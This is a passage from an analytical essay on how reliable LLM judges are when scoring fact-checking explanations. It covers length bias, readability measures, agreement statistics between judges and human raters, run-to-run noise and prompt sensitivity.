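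The AVeriTeC results are more surprising, because every version of REFLEX scored at least 4.61 for informativeness with explanations that averaged about 24 tokens. An average that high means at least 80% of the explanations received a 4 or a 5. One of Kong and colleagues' examples, for the claim about Spanish speakers in American schools, says only that the source shows the statistic is wrong, and gives no background. Other AVeriTeC explanations restate the evidence, which is new to a judge given only the claim. Even so, such high scores for so little text suggest that the judge gives most fluent explanations a 4 or a 5 whatever they contain.

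The unrefined REFLEX explanations on RAWFC are the clearest sign of a problem with length. They averaged 788 tokens, or roughly 600 words, and the one for Tom Hanks has him say "I knew that we were related" three times in a row. Refinement cut the average length by two thirds by removing passages whose internal representations point away from the direction REFLEX uses to steer the model. Kong and colleagues found that these passages were often redundant.

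Ten student volunteers and the judge both rated explanations for 30 RAWFC claims:

| Explanations | Informativeness, judge | Informativeness, people | Readability, judge | Readability, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrefined | 4.76 | 3.48 | 4.50 | 2.62 |
| Refined | 4.79 | 3.76 | 4.88 | 3.96 |

People's average readability rating rose by 1.34 points after refinement, and the judge's rose by 0.38. People also rated the shorter explanations as more informative, but the judge's informativeness scores were almost unchanged.

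The judge generally gives higher scores than people do, but this doesn't explain the whole gap on the long explanations. For CofCED's disconnected sentences, readability averaged 2.47 from the judge and 2.44 from people. The judge scored the fluent systems in the 2024 study about 0.9 to 1.4 points higher than people did, and the unrefined REFLEX explanations 1.88 points higher. People's ratings of the older systems match the 2024 figures exactly, so they apparently came from a different group of volunteers, and small differences between these gaps mean little.

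The judge's definition of readability may explain much of this. A repetitive text can still be grammatical and coherent, and the judge's prompt has no equivalent of the 2020 criterion of non-redundancy. The judge is also a language model, so repetition doesn't tire or bore it.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length, because refinement also removed repetition and irrelevant material, and the steering may have changed the rest of the text. People might not have objected to 600 words of well-organised background.

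### Tests that change only the length

A controlled test of the effect of length has to compare texts that contain the same facts. *Judging the Judges* (2026) used pairs of answers in which the longer answer elaborated on the shorter one without adding facts, and other pairs in which the longer answer was more complete. A judge that favored content over length should have shown no preference in the first set, or a slight one for the shorter answer, and should have chosen the longer answer in the second.

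On a scale where 0 means no preference, a Llama judge favoured the padded answers by 0.44, while a Claude judge slightly favoured the shorter ones, at −0.12. In the second set, the Llama judge identified the more complete answer 88% of the time and the Claude judge 96%. The Llama judge therefore favoured padding even though it could usually identify the more complete answer.

These were pairwise choices. *One Bias After Another* (2026) comes closer to pointwise scoring because it tested reward models, which give each text a single number and which developers use to train chatbots. The researchers had correct solutions to school maths problems rewritten at two to three times the length, with the same answer. They then measured how often each model scored a correct solution above an incorrect one:

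| Reward model | Correct solution concise | Correct solution verbose |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

DeBERTa, an older model, did much better when the correct solution was long. The other four did worse, so they seem to have penalised the extra words. Reward models learn to score from examples rather than by following a written definition, so we can't infer from these results whether GPT-3.5 favours longer or shorter text when given the four-score prompt. The results do show that a length effect found with one scorer may be reversed with another.

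Observational studies disagree too. In *MMReview* (2025), language models reviewing scientific papers tended to give longer papers higher scores, which didn't match human reviewers' judgments well. *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks* (2026) found correlations of at most 0.15 between answer length and score. GPT-5's answers were two to four times as long as those of the specially trained models but didn't score higher for it. Studies like these can't isolate the effect of length, because long papers may also differ from short ones in quality.

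A longer text sometimes deserves a higher informativeness score. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) cites a 2024 analysis concluding that longer answers win comparisons mainly because they contain more information, which the informativeness score is supposed to reward. Preferring longer text is a bias only when the extra text adds no relevant information.

This complicates any attempt to correct for length. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) had two models answer the same medical cases under three prompts that asked for different amounts of detail, and estimated how much the score rose with each additional character. The main part of its correction is

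adjusted score = score − β × (length − typical length)

where β is the estimated rise per character, or 0 if the estimate is negative. Suppose that β for informativeness were 0.001 per token and the typical explanation had 200 tokens. An explanation with 300 tokens and a score of 4.5 would then have an adjusted score of 4.4. But if the extra 100 tokens told the reader where the rumour came from, the correction would take away credit that the explanation had earned.

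### Readability formulas and cloze tests

Readability formulas are a much older way to measure how hard a text is, and they need no judge. Mundhra, Sato dos Santos and Benedikt (2026) used one in *Using LLMs for Explainable, Data-Driven Insight Generation from Time Series*, a study of machine-written explanations of financial forecasts. The Gunning fog index is

fog = 0.4 × (words ÷ sentences + 100 × complex words ÷ words)

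A complex word is usually one with three or more syllables, and a higher index means a harder text. The sentence "The blog post's headline announced a landmark decision, but the post did not mention one" has 15 words, and only "decision" (6.7% of the words) is complex, so its index is 0.4 × (15 + 6.7) ≈ 8.7.

Reversing the order of the 15 words makes the sentence meaningless but leaves the index at 8.7. Replacing the comma and "but" with a full stop lowers the index to about 5.7, although the text is hardly any easier to understand. Repeating the sentence ten times doesn't change the index, because the formula uses only averages and proportions. The fog index measures the length of sentences and words, so it can't detect bad grammar, incoherence or the repetition in REFLEX's long explanations.

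Mundhra and colleagues treated the index as only a rough guide and added a cloze test, in which a reader fills in missing words. Their version removes words that carry meaning, such as nouns and adjectives, and offers the correct word alongside others that fit the grammar but not the sense. For the sentence above, the options for the last word of "announced a landmark ..." might be "decision", "kitchen" and "rainfall". The score is the percentage of correct answers.

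A cloze test can detect incoherence, because missing words are harder to guess when the sentences around them don't fit together. The cloze score and the fog index also responded differently in the study. Giving the writing model summaries of news stories raised the cloze score from 45.2 to 47.3 but barely changed the fog index (from 17.5 to 17.6). Giving it example reports improved both, raising the cloze score to 51.3 and lowering the fog index to 16.5.

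A language model filled in the blanks in the cloze test, so the test measured how predictable the wording was to a model. A model may easily predict jargon that people find hard to read. Three people who used market reports in their work rated a sample of the generated explanations, and their recurring complaints included heavy jargon and too much fine detail. Repetition could even raise the cloze score, because a word missing from one sentence may appear in a copy of that sentence later in the text.

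| Measure | What it detects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fog index | Long sentences and long words | Grammar, coherence, repetition |
| Cloze test with a language model | Wording that doesn't fit its context | Jargon, repetition, the effort of reading |
| Judge's readability score | Disconnected sentences, as in CofCED's explanations | Much of the harm done by length and repetition |
| Questions put to human readers | Whether people understood the text | Whatever the questions leave out |

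None of the first three measures tests whether readers understood an explanation. For the Pelosi claim, a direct test would be to ask readers afterwards where the rumour came from and whether the Court had made any ruling. Readers of L-Defense's explanation could answer the second question but not the first, even if they found the text easy to read.

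## How closely do the judge's scores match human ratings?

The usual argument for trusting the four scores is that people give similar ones. In 2024, Bo Wang and colleagues asked ten English-speaking volunteers to rate six sets of explanations and found the volunteers' rankings "largely consistent" with ChatGPT's. Kong and colleagues later had ten undergraduates rate explanations from REFLEX. They reported correlations of 0.73 to 0.95 between the students' ratings and the judge's, and took this as support for using a language model as the judge.

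Both comparisons use averages for whole systems, so they provide no evidence of whether the judge's scores for single explanations match human ratings. They are fair evidence that the judge can tell a very good set of explanations from a very bad one, but weak evidence that it can rank systems of similar quality.

### Agreement on systems and on single explanations

Suppose three systems each explain the same four claims, and both people and a judge score the explanations for soundness. These numbers are invented:

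| System | People's scores | People's average | Judge's scores | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 5, 3, 3 | 4 | 5, 3, 5, 3 | 4 |
| B | 4, 4, 2, 2 | 3 | 4, 2, 4, 2 | 3 |
| C | 3, 3, 1, 1 | 2 | 3, 1, 3, 1 | 2 |

The mean difference is the judge's average score minus the average human rating. It shows whether the judge is lenient or harsh overall. Here it is 0, but the judge scores one explanation from each system two points too low and another two points too high, and these errors cancel out.

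The correlation between judge and people is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) ÷ √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

Here x is the judge's score, y is people's score, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. System-level agreement, calculated by applying the formula to the three pairs of system averages, is a perfect 1. It would still be 1 if the judge added a point to every score or compressed them all into half the range, because correlation does not depend on the judge's leniency or scale.

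Applying the same formula to the 12 pairs of individual scores gives an item-level agreement of 0.4. Even this overstates how well the judge distinguishes individual explanations, because the correlation comes entirely from A being better than C. Within each system the correlation is 0, so the judge's scores don't help identify that system's better explanations.

For labels such as "sound" and "not sound", researchers often use Cohen's kappa:

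κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If a score of 4 or 5 counts as "sound", people and the judge each call four of the 12 explanations sound. They give the same label to eight of the 12, so the observed agreement is 0.67. Two raters who each said "sound" at random a third of the time would agree with probability ⅓ × ⅓ + ⅔ × ⅔ = 0.56. Kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, is (0.67 − 0.56) ÷ (1 − 0.56) = 0.25, a much less impressive result than 67% agreement.

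A researcher could use this judge to compare systems A and C, but a news site could not use it to filter out unsound explanations, because it would pass half of the unsound ones from system A and block half of the sound ones.

### What the 2024 volunteers found

The table covers the 30 RAWFC claims that the volunteers rated. Each cell gives the judge's average first and people's second, and the last row is calculated from the others:

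| Explanations | Misleadingness | Informativeness | Soundness | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 1.53 / 1.47 | 4.50 / 3.61 | 4.77 / 3.89 | 4.77 / 3.86 |
| CofCED | 2.90 / 2.46 | 2.77 / 2.91 | 2.87 / 2.47 | 2.47 / 2.44 |
| ChatGPT, claim and reports | 2.07 / 2.22 | 4.43 / 3.22 | 4.67 / 3.38 | 4.73 / 3.57 |
| ChatGPT, claim only | 2.33 / 2.68 | 4.17 / 2.68 | 4.43 / 2.84 | 4.63 / 3.27 |
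| L-Defense with LLaMA2 | 1.87 / 2.12 | 4.50 / 3.48 | 4.67 / 3.37 | 4.67 / 3.49 |
| L-Defense with ChatGPT | 1.77 / 1.97 | 4.40 / 3.68 | 4.60 / 3.52 | 4.53 / 3.56 |
| Mean difference | −0.1 | +0.9 | +1.1 | +0.9 |

The judge's scores were about a point higher than people's on every scale except misleadingness, but the gap varied by system. The judge scored CofCED's copied sentences slightly lower than people did for informativeness. The gap was largest for the explanations ChatGPT wrote from the claim alone, which people liked least of the five fluent sets. The judge scored these 1.59 points higher than people did for soundness, compared with 0.88 points higher for the Oracle explanations.

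As a result, the judge's scores for the fluent systems are closer together than the volunteers' ratings. Among the five systems that use a language model, the judge's average soundness scores over 30 explanations span 0.34 points, while people's averages span 1.05. Someone who sees judged scores of 4.43 and 4.77 might think two systems are about equally sound when people rated them more than a point apart.

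The mean difference for misleadingness is small partly because positive and negative differences cancel out. The judge rated CofCED's sentences 0.44 points more misleading than people did, but it rated four of the five fluent sets (all except Oracle) 0.15 to 0.35 points less misleading. This fits the suspicion that poor style raises the judge's misleadingness score and good style lowers it, though six averages are too few to prove it.

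Bo Wang and colleagues are right that the judge's rankings mostly match people's. The six systems form 15 pairs for each criterion, or 60 in all. By a count from the table, the judge and people ordered 49 of them the same way. But many of those pairs are easy because they include either the Oracle explanations, which were written with access to the correct label, or CofCED's disconnected sentences. Without those two systems, six pairs remain per criterion. The judge ordered all six as people did for misleadingness, but only 11 of 18 for the other three criteria combined, where guessing would get about nine.

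Human raters and the judge both scored the ChatGPT version of L-Defense as less misleading than the LLaMA2 version. People also rated the ChatGPT version higher for informativeness, soundness and readability, but the judge gave the LLaMA2 version higher scores on all three.

On these 30 claims, the judge's preference was tiny, totalling three points for informativeness, two for soundness and four for readability. People's preference was also small, averaging 0.20, 0.15 and 0.07 points, so it could easily have reversed with different claims or volunteers. The judge's preference looks more stable, since it reappeared across all 200 RAWFC test claims, with gaps of 0.27, 0.26 and 0.13, and again on LIAR-RAW. If the volunteers were right, scoring more claims with the judge would only make a researcher more confident in the wrong choice.

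### Correlations from seven averages

Kong and colleagues report correlations between the judge's scores and human ratings of 0.95 for misleadingness, 0.73 for informativeness, 0.85 for soundness and 0.81 for readability. Correlating the averages in their table gives the same four figures, so each correlation uses just seven points. Five of these reuse the old figures for the 2024 systems other than CofCED. Only the two points for REFLEX, before and after refinement, are new.

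A correlation from seven points is very uncertain. The usual way to estimate how uncertain is Fisher's method, which first converts r to a quantity whose error is roughly normal:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)), with standard error 1 ÷ √(n − 3)

For informativeness, the correlation is r = 0.73, but with n = 7 the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.05 to 0.96, so the data are compatible with anything from no agreement to near-perfect agreement. Fisher's transformation converts r to z = 0.93, with a standard error of 1 ÷ √(7 − 3) = 0.5. The interval for z is 0.93 ± 1.96 × 0.5, or −0.05 to 1.91, which converts back to the correlations above.

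The table has the intervals for all four criteria, and the correlations recalculated for two other sets of systems:

| Criterion | Seven systems, as published | 95% interval | Six systems from 2024 | The same six without CofCED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleadingness | 0.95 | 0.69 to 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Informativeness | 0.73 | −0.05 to 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| Soundness | 0.85 | 0.27 to 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
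| Readability | 0.81 | 0.15 to 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.53 |

Only misleadingness has an interval that excludes a weak correlation. The intervals are probably too narrow, because Fisher's method assumes that the systems are independent, but three of the seven sets came from ChatGPT with different inputs, two from versions of L-Defense and two from versions of REFLEX.

The correlations also depend heavily on which systems a researcher includes. For readability, the 2024 figure of 0.94 comes mostly from the gap between CofCED and the other systems, and it drops to 0.53 without CofCED. For misleadingness, adding CofCED back to Kong and colleagues' seven systems would lower the correlation from 0.95 to 0.78, because the judge and people disagree most about CofCED. The informativeness correlation depends on the explanations ChatGPT wrote from the claim alone, which both the judge and people scored lowest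 of the seven. Without them, the correlation falls from 0.73 to about 0.35.

The judge's averages for REFLEX include 1.65 for misleadingness, 4.79 for informativeness and 4.88 for readability, none of which can be the average of 30 whole numbers. Such an average has to be a multiple of 1/30, so it can be 1.63 or 1.67 but not 1.65. All of the judge's 2024 averages fit this rule. The REFLEX averages must therefore come from some other number of scores, perhaps because Kong and colleagues ran the judge several times or a few replies failed. Either would be harmless, but it is also possible that the judge and the human raters scored different sets of texts.

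Both studies used ChatGPT as the judge. A newer model might match human ratings on the four criteria better or worse, so anyone who changes the judge has to repeat the comparison with people.

### How far the raters agreed with one another

Kong and colleagues measured agreement among their ten raters with Cronbach's alpha, which averaged 0.79. They call this acceptable, as most textbooks would. But Cronbach's alpha describes the reliability of the raters' combined score, and it rises with the number of raters. In its standard form it is

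α = k × r̄ ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r̄)

where k is the number of raters and r̄ is the average correlation between two of them. If Kong and colleagues calculated it across the ten raters, an alpha of 0.79 means that r̄ was only about 0.27. Two students rating the same explanations agreed rather loosely, and the average is respectable because it combines ten of them.

Disagreement between raters limits how well any judge could do on single explanations. If r̄ is 0.27, a judge that perfectly captured what the raters have in common would correlate at about √0.79 = 0.89 with the average of all ten, but only about √0.27 = 0.52 with one rater. A low item-level correlation with a single annotator may therefore be due as much to the annotator's ratings as to the judge's scores.

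For the pairwise comparisons, three annotators read two explanations of the same claim and chose the more misleading one. Their agreement was 0.70 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. If each side won about half the time, two annotators made the same choice in about 85% of cases.

Kappa describes agreement between individual annotators, so the 0.70 for comparisons is more fairly compared with the 0.27 for ratings than with the 0.79. This suggests that people are more consistent when they compare explanations than when they rate them. The true advantage of comparisons may be smaller, because the two tests used different claims and the comparisons covered only misleadingness.

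### Item-level agreement in other studies

Researchers in neighbouring fields have measured how well automatic judges agree with people on individual texts. The study closest to fact-checking is *ChatGPT Rates Natural Language Explanation Quality Like Humans* (Huang, Kwak and colleagues, 2024), in which a GPT-3.5 model from May 2023 rated 300 human-written explanations. Of these, 100 came from LIAR-PLUS, the collection of PolitiFact claims and justifications on which LIAR-RAW is based. The others explained logical inferences or why a post was hateful. Three trained graduate students rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for informativeness and clarity.

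The item-level correlations ranged from 0.64 to 0.89, which is good. Huang and colleagues then checked how often the model chose the same level as people, after grouping the scores into two or three levels or leaving all seven. These are the F1 scores for LIAR-PLUS, next to what a program would get by always giving the commonest answer:

| Levels | Informativeness, model | Informativeness, commonest answer | Clarity, model | Clarity, commonest answer |
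|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| 7 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.50 |

The perfect score for clarity is less impressive than it looks because people rated nearly all the justifications as high. On the seven-level scale, the model often missed the exact score, but its typical error was less than a point. A five-point scale falls between the last two rows, so a judge like this would probably be roughly right but often off by one.

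These results may not carry over to the four-score judge, even though both judges use GPT-3.5. Huang and colleagues gave their model examples of high and low scores, and they defined informativeness as how relevant the information is to understanding the reasoning, whereas the four-score prompt defines it only as whether the information is new. Their model also mostly scored explanations lower than people did, while Bo Wang and colleagues' judge scored fluent ones higher. Whether a judge is lenient evidently depends on the prompt, the texts or both.

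A judge can also agree with itself far more than it agrees with people, so the repeatable scores of a judge run at temperature 0 aren't necessarily accurate. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small models score 300 answers from GPT-2, a much older and weaker model, on a single scale from 0 to 100. Each judge scored every answer three times, and nine people scored them as well:

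| Measure | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| All three scores identical | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with people's average | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Average error, in points out of 100 | 27.7 | 18.6 |
| Mean difference, in points out of 100 | +23.0 | +9.5 |

LLaMA was more consistent than the other judge but less accurate, and both were lenient. Their correlations with human ratings were highest on factual questions (0.59 and 0.68) and low on reasoning questions (0.08 and 0.13). The low correlations suggest that small models may be poor judges of soundness, though 60 answers per category is a small sample.

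The two judges correlated with each other at 0.53, more than either did with the human raters, so a second judge that agrees with the first may just share its mistakes. Disagreement among the raters can't explain their low correlations with the judges, because pairs of raters correlated at 0.97 on average. That is unusually high for ratings of open-ended text, possibly because many answers from such a weak model were plainly wrong.

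Porbeck, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity*, tested newer judges on explanations of software bugs. Twelve people, mostly computer science students, read 24 explanations and gave each a pass or fail on four criteria. GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok-4.1-fast did the same. Porbeck and colleagues conclude that such judges are a reliable substitute for people on every criterion except brevity. The first column below is the share of labels on which judges and individual people agreed, averaged over the three judges. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures:

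| Criterion | Agreement | Agreement if the judge always said "pass" | Kappa for the three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the problem | 86.2% | 91.0% | 0.06 to 0.16 |
| Explains the cause clearly | 74.3% | 78.1% | −0.02 to 0.01 |
| Suggests what to do | 87.5% | 90.3% | 0.00 to 0.13 |
| Is brief | 57.9% | 58.3% | −0.01 to 0.07 |

On average, a judge that passed every explanation without reading it would have matched people better than these judges did. This doesn't prove that the judges are useless, because the published figures also imply that at least half of the raters passed each explanation on the first three criteria. "Pass" was therefore always the best possible answer on those criteria, and the study couldn't test whether a judge notices a bad explanation. On brevity, people were split, and a judge that always sided with the majority would have reached 66.7% agreement. The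 actual judges fell well short of that because they passed about 90% of the explanations, while people passed 58%.

The same problem could arise with the four scores. If nearly every fluent explanation in a sample is decent, high agreement on soundness is easy to get and shows little about the judge. A sample for testing a judge needs a fair number of explanations that people rate as bad.

The best item-level results come from a task where the correct explanations were known. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, studied explanations of circuits, which are groups of components inside a language model that together carry out a task. For example, one component might detect the letter x, and another might work out how often it has appeared so far. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the machine-written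 descriptions of the components with the correct ones, and the researchers used the lower of the two scores.

On 68 descriptions of components, kappa was 0.76 between judges and people and 0.83 between two people. On descriptions of the whole task, kappa was 0.80 and 0.96, respectively. Agreement between judges and people was therefore fairly close to agreement between two people on components, but less close on whole tasks.

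Khan and colleagues had people score another criterion, soundness, meaning whether a proposed experiment would really test a hypothesis. It resembles soundness in fact-checking more than the other two criteria do, because the rater has no correct text to compare with and has to follow the argument. Misleadingness is closer to the judges' task, since the prompt supplies the correct label. That may be why it has the highest of the four correlations in the REFLEX study.

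### Are lay readers the right standard?

The raters in both studies of the four criteria were volunteers or students with no stated training in fact-checking. That is a strength when rating readability, because most readers of fact-checks aren't specialists either, and readability depends on whether those readers find an explanation tedious or confusing. Where the raters' scores for REFLEX's long, repetitive explanations differed from the judge's, there is little reason to prefer the judge's.

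Human ratings of informativeness depend on what the rater already knows. An account of how the US Supreme Court works might be new to one student and familiar to another, so they could honestly rate it differently. Averaging over ten raters gives a sensible estimate for students like them, but perhaps not for older readers or people in another country. Lay readers also have trouble noticing what an explanation leaves out, because they may never have heard of the missing facts.

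Soundness is harder for lay raters to judge. L-Defense's explanation of the Pelosi claim is an argument from silence, and a lay rater may not know how much weight to give the silence. A rater who doesn't know can only report whether the argument sounds right, as the judge does. High agreement between lay raters and the judge could mean that both give high scores to the same fluent but faulty arguments.

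Misleadingness poses its own problem because people who have been misled don't know it. Raters who don't know the correct label therefore can't reliably report that an explanation has deceived them. Once they know the label, they are no longer in the position of an ordinary reader and are comparing a text with a label, as the judge does. Their agreement with the judge then shows only that the judge can make this comparison.

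Training makes raters more consistent. Huang and colleagues first used crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, accepting only Americans with at least 5,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of 98%. Agreement between these workers, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was only 0.14. They then recruited graduate students, showed them examples of low, moderate and high quality, and required at least nine correct answers out of ten in a qualifying test. Two of the eight candidates failed at first, and one failed again after more training. The remaining seven reached an alpha of 0.72.

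Some of that improvement probably came from more careful reading. But the training also taught the students a particular idea of quality, and the test removed someone who didn't share it. High agreement among trained raters shows that they apply the same standard, but not whether the standard is good. Even these raters agreed less on the PolitiFact justifications (0.67) than on the logical inferences (0.74), and Huang and colleagues were surprised that the justifications were no easier to agree on than explanations of hateful posts.

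Professional fact-checkers would be better judges of soundness, because they know what evidence usually exists and where to look for it. But they are expensive, and fact-checking organisations often disagree about the verdict itself. It would be sensible to have lay readers rate readability and informativeness, and fact-checkers rate soundness with the evidence in front of them.

Another option is to check whether explanations with better scores are more useful, instead of comparing the scores with human ratings. Porbeck and colleagues did this by giving each explanation to a model that had to repair the bug. They scored explanations on six criteria, four of them assessed by a judge. When DeepSeek-V3.2 had three kinds of information about the bug, 89% of its repairs passed the test with explanations from the top quarter of scores, and 34% passed with explanations from the bottom quarter.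 Without an explanation, 50% passed.

This result supports the scores more strongly than the human ratings in the same study do, and it suggests that a bad explanation can be worse than none. However, the test doesn't isolate the effect of the explanation, because the kinds of information varied and the repairing model received the same information as the model that wrote the explanation. Seeing the source code, for instance, could have improved both the explanation and the repair, even if the explanation didn't affect the repair.

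## What moves the scores when quality has not changed?

A judge can score the same explanation 4 on one run and 5 on the next, or change its score because someone reworded the prompt. The published averages of competing systems often differ by less than 0.1, so these changes can decide which system comes out ahead.

### Running the judge again

Two runs of the same prompt can easily produce different scores unless the temperature is 0. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three models judge whether summaries were consistent with their source articles. Each model judged every summary three times, with the same prompt and settings. In the table, alpha is Krippendorff's alpha between the three runs, treated as three raters. Accuracy is measured against human labels, with consistent and inconsistent summaries given equal weight.

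| Judge | Alpha between runs | Accuracy, one run | Accuracy, majority of three runs | Accuracy, no random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (small version) | 0.63 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

The same models also scored summaries from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. DeepSeek and Qwen were fairly stable on coherence and consistency, but all three models had low alphas on fluency, which covers grammar and style and is close to readability. This may be partly because alpha, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement. If a judge gives almost every text a 5 for fluency, a few changed scores are enough to lower alpha.

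A simpler measure is how often a judge gives its most common score for a text. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025), 12 judges each rated every chatbot answer ten times at a temperature of 0.7. The most consistent judges gave their most common score 70% to 80% of the time, and the least consistent did so 40% to 50% of the time.

Averaging over many claims removes much of this noise. If a judge's scores for one explanation have a standard deviation of 0.5 between runs, the noise in an average over n claims and k runs is

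0.5 ÷ √(n × k)

For one run over RAWFC's 200 test claims, the run-to-run standard error of a system's mean score is 0.035. For the difference between two systems, it is 0.035 × √2 = 0.05, which is more than the 0.04 gap between the two versions of L-Defense on misleadingness. Averaging five runs would reduce the error in the difference to 0.022. More runs don't reduce the uncertainty from the choice of claims, as a different 200 might have favoured a different system.

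*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, had GPT-4o mini score 200 items per task ten times. The 95% confidence intervals for the average scores were between 0.009 and 0.021 wide, depending on the metric. These intervals were narrow compared with the full spread between models but similar to the typical gap between neighbours in the ranking, so *MÖVE* recommends treating the ranking as broad tiers.

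Kong and colleagues estimated standard errors for the changes in REFLEX's scores: 0.033 for misleadingness, 0.016 for informativeness, 0.013 for soundness and 0.019 for readability. They don't explain whether these reflect repeated runs of the judge, differences between claims, or both. By the usual threshold of about two standard errors, a change in misleadingness would have to exceed 0.064 to be distinguishable from noise.

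Their results include 18 such changes, each measured against the model before adjustment, and eight are that large. All six changes on LIAR-RAW are improvements of at least 0.10. On RAWFC, one version improved by 0.11 and another got worse by 0.10. No change on AVeriTeC was that large. A single standard error for all three datasets is probably too low for RAWFC, which has the fewest test claims.

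Kong and colleagues added human comparisons to compensate for noise in the misleadingness scores. In most settings, annotators found REFLEX's explanations less misleading than the original model's, or about the same, although the results for Qwen-3 were less favourable. Where annotators favoured REFLEX more than the judge did, Kong and colleagues suggest that noise in the automatic scores may explain the difference. A consistent bias in the judge could have the same effect, and they would have had to rerun the judge on the same texts to tell the two apart.

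At a temperature of 0, a judge gives its most probable score whether that score has a probability of 0.95 or 0.4, which hides the judge's uncertainty. Haldar and Hockenmaier found that turning off sampling lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points compared with a single run. They conclude that it hurts accuracy, but the loss is no more than the standard deviation between runs. Taking the majority of three runs gained 1.2 to 2.5 points, which is a better argument for keeping some randomness.

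Neither approach corrects an error that all the runs share. In Tiwari's study, LLaMA-3-8B's scores for the same answer varied by only about 0.28 points out of 100 between runs, but they were still far from the human ratings.

Some newer models don't offer a temperature of 0. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) used a temperature of 0 for all its language model judges except Luna, a cheaper model related to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, because Luna accepts only a temperature of 1. Averaging several runs is the obvious way to get a stable score from such a judge.

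### Rewording the prompt

A judge model generates its score as a token whose probability depends on the whole prompt, including details unrelated to the explanation. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) varied three of these details: the order in which the prompt described the score levels, the symbols used for the scores, and the reference answer included in the prompt. These changes shifted the scores by different amounts for different models. The paper recommends describing the best level first, using letters or Roman numerals instead of ordinary numbers, and including an answer that deserves full marks where possible.

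The four-score prompt does none of this. It describes each scale from 1 to 5 but gives no example of a top-scoring explanation. The fact-checker's own justification could serve as one.

Describing the best level first isn't the same as reversing a scale. In the recommended format a top mark is still good, whereas a 5 for misleadingness is bad. The effect of the reversal is easy to test. A researcher could replace misleadingness with "agreement with the label", make 5 the best score, and have the judge rate the same explanations again. If the judge handles both scales properly, then

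agreement = 6 − misleadingness

and a system that averaged 1.9 for misleadingness should average about 4.1 for agreement. If it averaged 4.7 instead, close to its scores for soundness and readability, the judge would probably be giving general praise on every scale where high is good.

The number of points on the scale also matters. Girrbach and colleagues took pairs of answers for which GPT-4's preference was known and checked whether each judge, scoring the answers separately, gave the preferred one a higher score. They did this with a five-point and a ten-point scale. These are averages over the 12 judges, calculated from the published figures:

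| Result | Five-point scale | Ten-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer scored higher | 34% | 43% |
| Tie | 53% | 36% |
| Preferred answer scored lower | 13% | 21% |

The ten-point scale produced fewer ties than the five-point scale, but almost as many of the resolved ties became wrong answers as right ones. If a coin toss decides each remaining tie, the judges pick the preferred answer 60% of the time with five points and 61% with ten. A few judges improved, including Llama 3 70B, which went from 71% to 75%, but five others got slightly worse. A longer scale therefore helps only if the judge can make finer distinctions, and the extra points can give a false impression that it does.

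These results come from general chatbot answers, with the preferences of another model, GPT-4, as the standard. A judge of fact-checking explanations might behave differently, but the same test would work there with human preferences instead.

### Scores near the top of the scale

More than half of those pairs tied on the five-point scale because the judges gave high scores to nearly everything. On the ten-point scale, Qwen2.5 70B and a specialised judge called Selene-1 gave average scores between 7 and 8 even to the answers GPT-4 had rejected. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that most answers look strong when a judge has nothing to compare them against.

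The four scores can also run out of room to show improvement. REFLEX's refined explanations averaged 4.88 for readability on the 30 claims that people also rated. That average requires a judge to give at least 88% of the explanations a 5, and better text could raise it by at most 0.12. On AVeriTeC, every version of REFLEX averaged between 4.86 and 4.92 for soundness, so the scale had almost no room left to separate them.

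A ceiling like this can make two systems look equally good when they aren't. It also makes small differences look more reliable than they are, because scores that hardly vary have a small standard error. That may be why Kong and colleagues found the smallest standard error for soundness, the criterion whose published scores vary least.

Describing the score levels more clearly may not be enough to spread the scores out. Tiwari's prompt described the kind of answer that belonged in each fifth of the 100-point scale, and both judges still gave much higher scores than the human raters did.

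Girrbach and colleagues tried three ways to get finer scores out of the same judges:

| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Probability-weighted score | Average the possible scores, weighted by the model's probability for each, as in G-Eval | Better or equal at choosing between pairs; correlations with individual ratings about the same as for ordinary ten-point scores |
| Probability of "yes" | Ask whether the answer is good and use the probability of "yes" as the score | Better or equal on pairs, but most values fall close to 0 or 1, so they match individual ratings less well |
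| Probe | Train a small classifier on the judge's internal activations | Recovers useful scores from some judges whose probabilities are unreliable |

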